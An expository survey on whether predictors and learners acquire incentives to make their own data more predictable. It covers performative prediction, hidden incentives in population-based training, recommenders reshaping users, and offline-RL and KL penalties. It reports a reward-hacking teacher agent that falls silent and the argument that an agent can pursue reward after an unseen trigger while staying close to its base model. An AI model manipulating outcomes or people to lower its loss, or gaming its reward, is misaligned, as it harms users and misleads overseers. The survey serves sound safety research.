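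Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, answered that they had meant "sentience" in a modest, technical sense, defined in their original paper as being responsive to sensory impressions. They denied overselling the work, accepted that they had left out some earlier research identified by their critics, and suggested that future papers include glossaries. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* avoids the word because some people use it for mere responsiveness and others for experiences that feel good or bad. Kagan and colleagues' reply makes the claim about sentience less dramatic, but it contains no new evidence on whether unpredictability caused the learning.

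### Other routes to the same behaviour

A baby may stare at a stranger out of unease or turn away from something delightful because it is overwhelming, so looking at something isn't the same as wanting it. In active inference, an agent can look at something because it prefers the observation or because it expects information, and the length of the look doesn't distinguish the two.

The surprise calculated in these studies also depends on the researcher's model of the learner. Suppose two toys, A and B, have taken turns for ten events, ending with B. A learner that only counts them gives each toy a probability of one half, so the next A has 1 bit of surprise. A learner that predicts each toy from the previous one, again starting with one imagined occurrence of each outcome, has seen A follow B four times out of four. It gives the next A a probability of 5/6, or 0.26 bits of surprise. The first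 value is close to the one infants preferred, while the second makes the event fairly predictable. Kidd and colleagues report that their U-shaped curve doesn't depend much on how strongly the learner initially expects all events to be equally likely, but this result doesn't show which patterns an infant can detect.

Many theories predict a preference for moderate surprise. Infants may want as much information as they can absorb, the fastest progress in learning, or a comfortable level of arousal, an older explanation that Kidd and colleagues also mention. They may also look away from rare events because these take too much effort to remember. A U-shaped curve could even come from a group in which no infant prefers moderate surprise. If some infants mainly look away when bored and others mainly when startled, the average rate of looking away will be high at both ends. To rule this out, researchers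 would have to find the U-shaped curve in individual infants. To separate the other explanations, they would have to vary what can be learned while holding surprise constant.

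## Whether a trained predictor learns to seek easier data

Unlike researchers who study infants or neurons, engineers who train a language model know its objective exactly, which is to assign a high probability to the next token. This objective includes no instruction to change the model's surroundings. But easier text would also lower the model's average surprise, and its outputs can influence what people write and what developers later use for training. A system trained only to predict might therefore learn to make its data easier to predict, if training reinforces doing so.

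### Why gradient descent gives no credit for easier data

Steven Byrnes, the critic of the free-energy principle, argued in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019) that a trained predictor wouldn't learn to seek easier data. He was responding to the worry that a very capable system, trained only to fill in hidden parts of files, would manipulate or threaten people into giving it files full of zeros. Gradient descent only corrects the model's predictions about files it has already been given. If the model happened to find a way to get easier files, later corrections would be as likely to remove the habit as to keep it.

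Byrnes assumed that engineers choose the data, and the order in which the model sees them, before training starts. The mathematics shows why this matters. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and ℓ(x) for its surprise at data x. If the data are fixed, changing θ can lower the surprise only by improving the predictions. If the model's outputs affect the data, then the distribution of the data, P_θ, also depends on θ, and the gradient of the expected surprise has two parts:

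E[∇ℓ(x)] + E[ℓ(x) ∇ ln P_θ(x)]

The left-hand part improves the predictions of whatever data arrive. The right-hand part favours changes that make low-surprise data more likely. Ordinary training computes only the left-hand part, even when the predictor's outputs affect the data, because the program treats each item as fixed. Reinforcement learning also estimates the right-hand part.

Fixing the data therefore removes the predictor's incentive to seek easier data. If the data aren't fixed, the incentive exists but ordinary gradient descent doesn't respond to it, so whether the predictor learns to do so depends on the learning algorithm.

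### When the answers affect the data

Byrnes soon became less confident, because engineers might want a model whose answers determine what it reads next. In his example, they ask it to name a promising material for solar cells and then train it on papers about that material. Suppose the model gives pyrite a probability of 60% and hematite 40%. It predicts that the next paper will be one of a thousand equally likely papers if the answer is pyrite, or one of two equally likely papers if the answer is hematite. If the model draws its answer from the 60% and 40% probabilities, it will usually output pyrite. If it searches for the most probable combination of answer and paper, it will output hematite, because each hematite combination has a probability of 20% and each pyrite combination 0.06%. The search selects the answer that leads to more predictable reading, though nobody trained the model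 to do so.

A reader pointed out that this choice is inconsistent. The probability of "pyrite" already includes every paper that might follow, so a varied or confusing literature is no evidence against the answer. A language model that predicts one token at a time and samples from its predictions avoids the mistake automatically. Byrnes agreed but thought that a system relying on rules of thumb might still make the mistake. Two years later, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, he treated it as one reasoning error among many and thought a capable system would probably learn to correct it.

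The later post also makes the original argument more precise. Byrnes uses "postdiction" for a guess about something that has already happened. GPT-3 learned by postdiction, because people had already written its training text when it guessed each word, so training gave it no incentive to influence the answer. A system trained to forecast tomorrow's events could have such an incentive. Byrnes also thinks backpropagation, the usual way of calculating gradients, offers some protection, because it follows only the effects that pass through the network's intended calculations. Trial and error would reinforce anything that lowered the loss, including corrupting the computer's memory.

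Self-fulfilling forecasts can still arise without any such incentive. Suppose people secretly watch a model's predictions about share prices. When it predicts a rise, they buy, and the price goes up. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing, and the price often doesn't fall. The model gradually stops predicting falls. Each step corrects a past error, but together the steps lead to self-fulfilling forecasts. Byrnes suggests giving the model data on what the watchers did, so that it can learn why the price rose.

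One commenter objected that even without an incentive, gradient descent might still find a model with aims of its own because such a model is a simpler solution. Byrnes replied that a model incapable of planning in the real world would be simpler still, and just as good at filling in hidden data. Neither had an experiment to settle the question.

### Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski explored self-fulfilling predictions in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), about a machine that can forecast almost anything. *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, a LessWrong page, defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that becomes more likely because someone makes it.

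In a discussion of the story with readers, Demski described a person who often does what the machine predicts if she can see how. At first the machine predicts her ordinary behaviour. Hearing the predictions makes her behaviour slightly more regular, the machine learns the new regularities, and her behaviour becomes still more regular. The predictions that work best as suggestions are the ones that last. The machine and the person therefore arrive at a self-fulfilling prediction without either of them searching for one.

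Readers disagreed about whether the machine would also search for them itself. One argued that the machine has no reason to give itself a special place in its world model, just as having a brain doesn't tell us how brains work. Another replied that training favours simple models. On this view, if the data contain enough information about the machine, it will need a model of itself, and reusing its prediction machinery to predict its own predictions would take a shorter description than having a second copy.

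### What a forecaster gains by influencing the outcome

Suppose a famous food critic announces the probability, q, that a new café will survive its first year. A confident forecast attracts customers, so the café's true chance of survival is 0.1 + 0.8q. The only forecast that matches its own consequences is 0.5, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 is also 0.5. If we score the critic by surprise, the expected losses in bits are:

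| Forecast | True chance | Entropy | KL divergence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.680 | 0.043 | 0.723 |
| 0.963 | 0.871 | 0.556 | 0.108 | 0.664 |

The error in a forecast of 0.9 adds 0.043 bits to the loss, but the forecast also makes the café's fate easier to predict, which subtracts 0.32 bits. The forecast with the lowest loss is 0.963, which exaggerates the café's chances even after taking the extra customers into account. A forecast of 0.037 has the same loss and probably ruins the café. The critic can therefore reduce the loss by making either outcome more certain. The accurate forecast, 0.5, has a higher loss than any other forecast between 0.01 and 0.99.

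Surprise is a proper scoring rule. When forecasts can't affect outcomes, a forecaster scored by such a rule gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what she believes. *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that honest reporting is generally no longer optimal when predictions are performative, meaning that they influence what they predict. The paper calls a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after the forecaster has announced it.

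Oesterheld and colleagues also derive a condition that the best forecast must satisfy. If f(q) is the true chance after forecast q, and f′(q) is the rate at which it changes with the forecast, their condition for this kind of loss becomes

q − f(q) = f′(q) × q(1 − q) × ln(q / (1 − q))

The left-hand side is the exaggeration. If the forecast has no influence, f′(q) is zero and the best forecast is the true chance. For the café, f′(q) is 0.8, and both sides equal 0.093 when the forecast is 0.963.

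### Retraining is different from minimising the loss

A system that learns from past results may never learn that exaggerating its forecasts can lower its loss. Suppose the critic forecasts a 0.9 chance of survival for many similar cafés, finds that 82% survive, and changes her forecast to 0.82. Then 75.6% of the next group survive, so she changes it again. Each round moves her forecast a fifth of the way to 0.5. Her forecasts become accurate, but her loss rises from 0.72 bits towards 1 because the cafés' survival becomes harder to predict.

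The two results have names in performative prediction, a framework that Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it causes would leave it unchanged, as with the forecast of 0.5. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data which that other model would cause, as with 0.963. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a forecaster who aims for stability does have an incentive to report a fixed point.

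The difference comes from the two parts of the gradient. At a forecast of 0.6, the part that ordinary training computes pushes the forecast down towards 0.5. The part that accounts for the forecast's effect on the outcome pushes it up, almost four times as strongly. Programmers can leave out the second part with a stop-gradient, which makes the program treat the outcome as fixed. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) is named after the result.

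Retraining can also end in predictable data. Suppose instead that the café's chance is 0.9 after any forecast above one half and 0.1 after any forecast below it. If the first forecast is 0.6, retraining moves it to 0.9, where it stays, and the loss falls to 0.469 bits. The loss falls because of how the customers respond, since retraining moves towards a fixed point whether the loss there is high or low.

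Researchers have also tried to change the scoring so that forecasters have no reason to exaggerate. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* finds that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) considers forecasts that are conditional on the variables through which a forecast affects the outcome. If the critic affects the café only through its number of customers, she could forecast its chance of survival for each possible number. Her announcement can't change the correct answers to these forecasts, but the usual proper scoring rules still fail to elicit them.

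*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) scores predictors against one another, so that one can gain only what another loses. When two predictors face the same outcome, its entropy cancels in the difference between their losses, as it did in Schmidhuber's reward for compression, so neither can improve its score by making the outcome easier for both to predict. In toy experiments, models trained this way did not learn to influence outcomes, even in environments that encouraged it. The training also removed this behaviour from models that already had it, faster and more thoroughly than taking away the incentive did.

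### Selecting learners by their results

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested which learning algorithms respond to this kind of incentive. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's input data caused by its own outputs. They call an incentive for this shift present if the shift would improve the learner's performance, and hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there.

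In the supervised-learning test, a learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step, each with mean zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is normally σ², but it falls to zero for one step if the learner's previous prediction for y₂ was above 0.5. The loss is the squared error.

The intended solution is to predict zero for both numbers, which gives an average loss of σ² + 1 per step. A learner that always predicts just above 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to its average loss on y₂ but removes the whole σ² loss on y₁ at the next step. This lowers the total whenever σ² is above 0.25. If σ² is 1, the average loss falls from 2 to about 1.25.

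Ordinary gradient descent learned the intended solution, as Byrnes's argument suggests. The error on y₂ pulls the prediction for y₂ back towards zero, and the current error on y₁ doesn't depend on that prediction, so the gradient doesn't reflect the later reduction in error.

The researchers then added population-based training, an existing method that trains many learners in parallel. After every T steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The loss stayed the same, but a learner that has just predicted above 0.5 for y₂ gets an easier y₁, so it is more likely to score well and have its parameters copied. Many of the large populations learned to predict above 0.5. Larger populations are more likely to contain such a learner by chance, and a smaller T gives the method more opportunities to copy it.

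Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that predicts above 0.5 still incurs the 0.25 loss, but the next learner in that copy gets the easier y₁. Context swapping reduced the behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary training.

### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

Another test used reinforcement learning. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did at the previous step:

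| Previous action | Reward for defecting | Reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns ½ more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so that only the current reward counted. Agents that followed this myopic objective should defect.

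Without population-based training, the agents defected. Large populations trained with it often cooperated, and context swapping again prevented most of this cooperation. The remaining cooperation came from small populations with short intervals. A population of ten with an interval of one step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Cooperation also appeared with one-step intervals without swapping, so a longer horizon can't fully explain it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favours cooperators because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step, and so tends to have a higher reward. In their example, one of five cooperating agents starts to defect, earns ½ and is copied over a neighbour. At the next step its reward falls to −½, so the method overwrites it instead of another cooperator, and defection doesn't spread.

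Two further experiments separated the explanations. The researchers replaced population-based training with an outer learning algorithm that maximised total reward over the last T steps. Agents then cooperated only if T was greater than one, which shows that a longer horizon can be enough for cooperation.

They tested the correlation with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. The agents used no outer algorithm and ignored future rewards, but 10 of 30 still learned to cooperate most of the time. Because an agent usually repeats its last action, its estimate for cooperating comes mainly from steps that followed cooperation, and its estimate for defecting from steps that followed defection. Defecting therefore looks no better than cooperating. Cooperation emerged only when they chose favourable starting conditions, and context swapping prevented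 it. In longer runs without swapping, it persisted for 50,000 steps.

A myopic objective therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. If any part of training compares results that depend on the learner's earlier outputs, it can reward the learner for changing its data.

### A simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the click.

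Recommendations change who uses the service and what they want. Users who like the top article become more likely to return, and those who dislike it become less likely to. When a user sees an article at the top, that type of user also becomes more interested in similar articles.

The researchers ran 20 trials with and without population-based training, which selects recommenders by accuracy. Each trial used 20 recommenders. With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but the users also changed faster, and their interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the service usually had only one type of user left. At equal accuracy, selection was associated with smaller changes than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and larger changes above 60%, perhaps because only fairly good predictors could benefit from the incentive.

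Context swapping had no clear effect here on the changes in users when combined with selection, and without selection it mostly made learning harder. The copies of the service start with the same users but become different over time, so what a recommender learns in one may be wrong in the next. The results also depended on the settings, and held when the user types began in roughly equal numbers and the user base changed faster than people's interests.

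The ordinary recommenders changed their users too, because the researchers had built these effects into the simulation. The experiment shows that selection can speed up or enlarge such changes, but it can't show how strongly real recommendations affect people.

### Do real recommenders make people predictable?

Stuart Russell made this claim widely known in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he argues that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks will learn to change its users' preferences to make them more predictable. Krueger and colleagues are more cautious. They say that a system can improve its measured performance by driving away people it predicts badly, and that hidden incentives may play some part in the spread of fake news and filter bubbles.

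However, getting more clicks is a different goal from making clicks easier to predict. Suppose one person clicks on 5% of the articles she sees and another clicks on half, both at random. The first person's clicks have an entropy of 0.29 bits per article and the second's 1 bit. A recommender would therefore score better on prediction with the first person but get more clicks from the second. Russell's argument works for people whose clicks become both frequent and predictable, such as someone who comes to click on every article about one politician.

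The learning algorithm also matters. A recommender trained on yesterday's clicks, and given no credit for how its choices affected today's clicks, resembles the learners that passed Krueger's tests. If engineers train it to maximise engagement over months, or try several versions on users and keep the most successful, they may reward it for changing people.

Krueger and colleagues review evidence from real services, mostly about what people see and believe. One study of 50,000 American internet users found that using social media and search engines was associated with more exposure to opposing views, but also with greater ideological distance between users. Facebook's researchers found that its news feed made the posts people saw more uniform, almost as much as their choice of friends did. Another study found that the range of items a recommender offered narrowed over time. Experiments show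 that seeing a false news story even once makes people more likely to believe it, which supports the simulation's assumption that exposure can change people.

None of these findings shows that recommenders make people easier to predict. A recommender's accuracy would improve as it collected more data about each person, even if nobody changed. To separate these effects, researchers could randomly assign people to different recommenders for several months, then offer everyone the same list of articles and use an independent model to predict their choices. If people given recommenders trained on long-term engagement had become more predictable, that would be direct evidence for the claim. Researchers would also need to compare training methods, since recommendations might narrow people's interests even if the algorithm had no incentive to do so.

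### Predictable parts of fixed data

A learner that can't affect its data may still be able to choose which part to represent. Liu (2026) argues in *The Predictive-Causal Gap* that predictive training favours whatever is easiest to predict. Suppose an engineer wants a model of a small boat, but the data also describe the tide. If the tide changes more slowly and less randomly than the boat, a model trained to predict the data may represent mainly the tide.

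Liu studies this with an encoder that compresses the state of a "system" (the boat) and its "environment" (the tide) into one number, and a predictor that forecasts the number's next value. In Liu's main example, the squared error is 0.174 when the encoder represents only the system, 0.100 when it represents only the environment, and 0.074 for the best mixture. Liu concludes that larger models won't solve the problem, because they will only get better at finding representations with low error.

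The example is less convincing than these figures suggest, because the encoder chooses the number it will be tested on and can succeed by choosing one that hardly varies. From Liu's figures, the system variable has a variance of 2.31, and the predictor explains 92% of it. The best mixture has a variance of just 0.074, and the predictor explains almost none of it. The system and the environment nearly cancel each other out in this mixture, leaving a little noise, so choosing it is much like seeking out a dark room. The mixture also gives slightly more weight to the system than to the environment (0.72 against 0.69), although under Liu's theorem the environment should have more.

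Liu also trained 2,695 neural encoders on problems of this kind. On average, 49% of their sensitivity was to the system, which doesn't show a general bias toward the environment. Liu reports 539 combinations of settings, but the listed values would give 2,450. In larger examples with 10 to 100 environment variables, the best linear encoder was almost completely insensitive to the system.

Another experiment avoids the problem of the self-chosen target. Liu trained some networks to predict only a simulated oscillator, and others to predict both the oscillator and the randomly changing environment coupled to it. The networks that predicted both represented mainly the environment in 55% of runs, compared with 24% for those that predicted only the oscillator. When Liu changed the environment, the median error of the networks that predicted both rose by 82%, while that of the oscillator-only networks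 stayed the same. This supports the modest conclusion that a network's representation depends on what its designers train it to predict.

Liu extends the argument to language models, but they have less freedom than these encoders because their loss includes every token in the training text, and they can't replace a difficult token with an easier one. A language model with limited capacity might still learn the regular parts of the text first. That would bias what it learns from its data, but wouldn't train it to seek different data.

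### Language models and the loop from output to input

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, describe language models as unusual active-inference agents, with training as a form of perception and outputs as actions. People publish the outputs, pass them to other software, carry out the plans they contain, and adopt their explanations. Some of the effects appear in the text used to train later models.

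In 2023 this loop from action to observation was weak. Developers trained a new generation of models only about once a year, and the effects of earlier outputs mostly did not feed back into training. Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to strengthen the loop by training new models on published outputs, fine-tuning them on conversations with users, or updating them continuously. They predicted that models would then become more aware of themselves and learn to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more like agents.

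An earlier essay, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, describes how this could happen. A model finds a good way to explain a formula, users learn the explanation, and it spreads to papers and blogs. The next round of training then reinforces whatever calculation produced the explanation. Training could therefore select calculations that bring the world's text closer to what the model predicts.

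This could make some of a model's outputs more common. But training reinforces the explanation because it appears in the new text, and would do the same for a confusing explanation that people had copied as often. Training therefore favours outputs that spread widely, whether or not they make later text easier to predict. The café critic's forecasts also affected the data she was retrained on, and retraining made that data harder to predict. For the drive that Kulveit and colleagues predict to appear, something would have to favour models that had made their own later data easier to predict, as population-based training did. Developers might do this unintentionally if they ran several models with different groups of users, retrained each on its own conversations, and kept the one with the lowest loss.

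A closed loop can still make the data more familiar without any such selection. If a model samples text from its own distribution, its KL divergence on that text is zero on average, however random the text is. A similar successor will also have a fairly low KL divergence on it. As the share of such text in the data grows, the successor's average KL divergence may fall.

The comparison with active inference also fails in other ways. In Daniel Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit explains that an active-inference system with no built-in preferences would by default try to make its environment more predictable. Animals' innate expectations prevent this, but he agrees that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, supplies nothing equivalent. Later training might instil some fixed beliefs, for example about what a helpful assistant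 would say. Filan doubts that these are as deep as animals' innate expectations, since people can remove a large model's safety training for less than $100.

Active-inference agents also distinguish their actions from their observations, but a language model may not. During a conversation, the model's output becomes part of its input, so if it invents an expert, it may then treat the invention as evidence that the expert exists. Ortega and Braun treat actions as interventions to prevent this error. Kulveit and colleagues compare the error to a delusion in which people attribute their own movements to someone else.

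In a conversation, the model's outputs become part of its later input, but in ordinary use this doesn't change its parameters. Pre-training teaches the model to estimate the next token, and the program then samples from that estimate. It doesn't teach the model to score plans by their expected free energy or by how predictable the rest of the conversation will be. Reinforcement learning after pre-training can reward an output for what follows from it, which pre-training doesn't do.

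## Reinforcement learners and language models held near their training data

Pre-training doesn't reward a model for seeking familiar data, but engineers often add an incentive to do so. They penalise a robot for entering states that its world model predicts poorly, or a language model for writing text that an earlier version would rarely have written. They do this because these systems are unreliable away from their training data, and rarely to make the system's experience shorter to describe.

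### How planning exposes a model's errors

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try out actions in the real environment. This suits fields such as healthcare and driving, where trial and error is dangerous. The agent can train a world model on the records and practise inside it. But it will favour actions that the model predicts will bring a high reward, and some of those predictions are high only because the model is wrong.

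Suppose the robot knows one delivery route well and correctly predicts a reward of 7 for it. There are 100 other routes it has never tried. Each would give a reward of 5, but the robot's predictions for them contain random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the 100 predictions will be about 10, so the robot picks that route and gets 5. With more untried routes, the overestimate would be larger. An agent that kept learning as it acted would correct its model after getting the lower reward, but an offline agent has to settle on a policy before it can test its predictions.

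Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proposed charging the agent for its model's uncertainty. Their method has four steps:

1. Train several neural networks on the records. Given a state and an action, each network predicts the next state and the reward as a bell curve, with a mean and a spread.
2. For each state and action, take the largest spread that any of the networks gives. Call this u.
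3. Replace the predicted reward r with r − λu, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
4. Train a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on the penalised reward, using short imagined runs that start from recorded states.

Suppose u is 2 for the untried routes and 0.1 for the known one. With a λ of 1, the best untried route scores 8 and the known route scores 6.9, so the robot still takes the untried route. With a λ of 2, the scores are 6 and 6.8, and the robot takes the known route.

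Yu and colleagues prove that if u is never smaller than the model's true error, and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised score can't exceed the reward it would really earn. In this proof, u measures unfamiliarity, because it bounds the model's error. The spread they use in practice has no such guarantee, and it also includes randomness the networks have correctly learned to expect. The agent would therefore be penalised for entering room C, with its fair coin, however well it knew the room. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods of this kind as typically using disagreement between the networks instead, which comes closer to measuring unfamiliarity alone.

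Yu and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets from D4RL, a collection of recordings of simulated running and hopping robots. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. Their agent averaged 36.7, while the model-based method they had started from, which has no penalty, averaged 23.5. Their agent beat that method on 11 of the 12 datasets. However, a method that stayed close to the recorded actions beat their agent on every dataset recorded from a single half-trained policy. They suspect that those recordings contained too few different actions to train a good model.

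The penalised agent still enters unfamiliar states when the reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty. In another test, the recordings showed a four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the new task was to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The penalised agent scored 2,531, more than the best recorded run (2,312), while the agent without the penalty scored 14.

### Whether the penalty is still needed

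Later methods changed what the penalty measures. MOPO penalises uncertainty about the next state, while MOBILE, a later method, penalises uncertainty about the estimated value of what follows an action (*Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on a later version of the D4RL datasets. MOPO averages 70.3, MOBILE 80.0 and VIPO, the best of the penalised methods in the comparison, 83.6. The paper's own agent, which has no penalty, averages 80.1.

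They illustrate their reasoning with two slot machines. One pays out half the time, and the agent's records cover only that one. The networks' predictions differ about ten times as much for the other machine, so an agent penalised heavily enough for this disagreement never plays it, even if it always pays. Their agent treats the networks as rival hypotheses. It has a memory and trains in worlds drawn from all of them, so it learns to try the unknown machine briefly and then settle on the better one. The agent loses a little when the unknown machine is worse and gains a lot when it is better.

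Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to their own agent and varied its strength:

| Penalty strength | D4RL running tasks | NeoRL running tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

Results on individual datasets varied widely around the averages. Heavy penalties did significant harm on six of eight datasets recorded from poor policies, but on one hopping dataset a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. Without a penalty, the agent was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets that covered a narrow range of behaviour. Ni and colleagues also chose some settings for each dataset by testing in the real environment, which is common in the field but impossible for someone who has only the recorded data.

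Their agent still relies on familiarity during training, when it stops an imagined run if the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. After deployment, however, nothing discourages it from entering unfamiliar situations.

Offline penalties keep the agent to familiar states and actions, which it prefers because the designer wrote that preference into its reward. Like the frozen model in room B, MOPO's agent can't learn after training, so an unfamiliar state stays unfamiliar. Such states pose less risk to an agent that can keep learning.

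### The KL penalty on language models

After pre-training, engineers often train a language model by reinforcement learning, with rewards that may come from another network trained to imitate human ratings. These rewards are imperfect, and the model can find text that scores highly but nobody wants. Engineers therefore often add the KL penalty for departing from a default policy, which here is the base model (the model before this training). In this case the penalty keeps the model's actions, the tokens it writes, familiar.

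If the base model behaves in a certain way with probability p, a policy that always behaves that way has a KL divergence from the base model of ln(1/p) nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). A limit of 10 nats therefore allows a policy to always do something the base model would do once in 22,000 times.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the penalty offers less protection than it seems to, because the base model only imitates the people its designers trust. Suppose a receptionist never hangs up on callers, and a model of her hangs up 1% of the time. The KL divergence of the model from her behaviour is 0.014 bits, so it is a good imitation by the usual measure. An agent that copies the model exactly incurs no penalty, even though it sometimes hangs up on callers and she never does.

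The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that fits the records, there is another that predicts the same behaviour until some event E and near-maximal reward-seeking afterwards. If E has never happened, the records contain no evidence against the added clause. The clause adds Δ bits to the program, so the imitator still assigns the altered hypotheses a probability of at least about 2 to the power −Δ. An agent that waits for E and then pursues reward therefore incurs a total penalty of at most about Δ bits, however long it continues.

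This is the same inequality that limited the extra bits the robot needed to learn about the unfamiliar workshop to log₂(1/w_θ). Here it means that an agent can adopt inhuman behaviour while diverging only slightly from the model. Δ is small if the reward and the event are simple to describe. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the bound extremely slowly. Staying close to a model is a weak constraint in situations where the model's predictions are uncertain.

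They then trained an agent based on Mixtral, a language model, to play a teacher in a written conversation. Its reward was another network's score for how positive the student's replies were, and it had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to write nothing. The student then wrote nothing either, and empty replies were scored as neutral, which gave half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

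The agents used most of their penalty budget on the first few empty replies. After that, the base model, whose predictions depend on the conversation so far, also assigned a high probability to silence, so staying silent added almost no penalty. The penalty therefore favoured repetition, because repeating an unlikely action made it more likely under the base model. In longer conversations with the same budget, the share of empty replies stayed the same or rose.

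The experiment supports only part of the argument. According to the theorem, policies with nearly maximal reward are simple and therefore diverge little from the imitator, but silence was simple for other reasons. Nobody measured how often real teachers fall silent, though Cohen and colleagues reasonably doubt that it is as often as once in 22,000 conversations. As a remedy, they suggest an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its leading hypotheses, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If one of those hypotheses is correct, an agent that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the person, but no practical version of the imitator exists yet.

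### Staying close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning can keep a model near its starting point even when the reward does not encourage it to stay there. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They rewarded only success. They also trained copies by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate answers supplied from outside. At equal performance on the new task, the reinforcement learners had lost much less of their earlier ability on tests of areas such as general knowledge and programming.

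Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training answers come from. A reinforcement learner samples answers from itself, which is called on-policy training, and becomes more likely to give those that succeed. They studied this with a small network that is shown a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity (even or odd). Suppose that for some even digit the network starts with a 30% probability of saying 4, 10% of saying 8, and 60% of naming an odd digit. If it keeps only its correct answers, it will say 4 three quarters of the time and 8 otherwise, which puts it 1.32 bits from where it started. If it learns from a supervisor's labels that are always 8, it will also always be correct, but it will end up 3.32 bits away.

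Keeping only the successful answers provably gives the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting distribution. Reinforcement learning with a success-or-failure reward also converges on the closest successful policy, under some conditions on the policies that the network can represent.

To test whether closeness itself protects old abilities, they calculated which labels would move the digit network least and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than the reinforcement learner. On the chemistry questions, they compared four training methods, which differed in whether the model trained on its own answers and whether it also learned from wrong answers. Only training on its own answers affected how much it forgot.

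KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting with the digits and 71% with the language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites the 96% figure, although the 71% figure is more relevant to language models. The relation also doesn't seem to be universal. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models drifted almost equally far by another measure of distance, but one retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds in a simplified mathematical setting that supervised fine-tuning can cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning if the starting policy has a single peak, but that reinforcement learning causes less if the policy has several peaks, which is probably closer to a language model.

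Here the optimiser keeps the model's own outputs familiar, since the reward doesn't mention the starting model. Like the SMiRL agent in the haunted house, the learner can reinforce only what it already tries. The result doesn't show that the model prefers familiar outputs, and the researchers chose all of its questions.

### Rewarding a model's own confidence

In 2025, several groups rewarded language models for being confident in their own answers, without telling them which answers were correct. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used the negative entropy of the model's predictions as the only reward. A close variant scores an answer by the average log probability the model gave its tokens, which is the negative of their average surprise.

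This is close to the objective of the robot with the log, but applied to text that the model writes itself. The KL divergence is already zero because the model is scored on its own samples, so the model can increase its reward only by lowering the entropy. The reward therefore favours predictable text rather than familiar text, although researchers describe it in terms of confidence.

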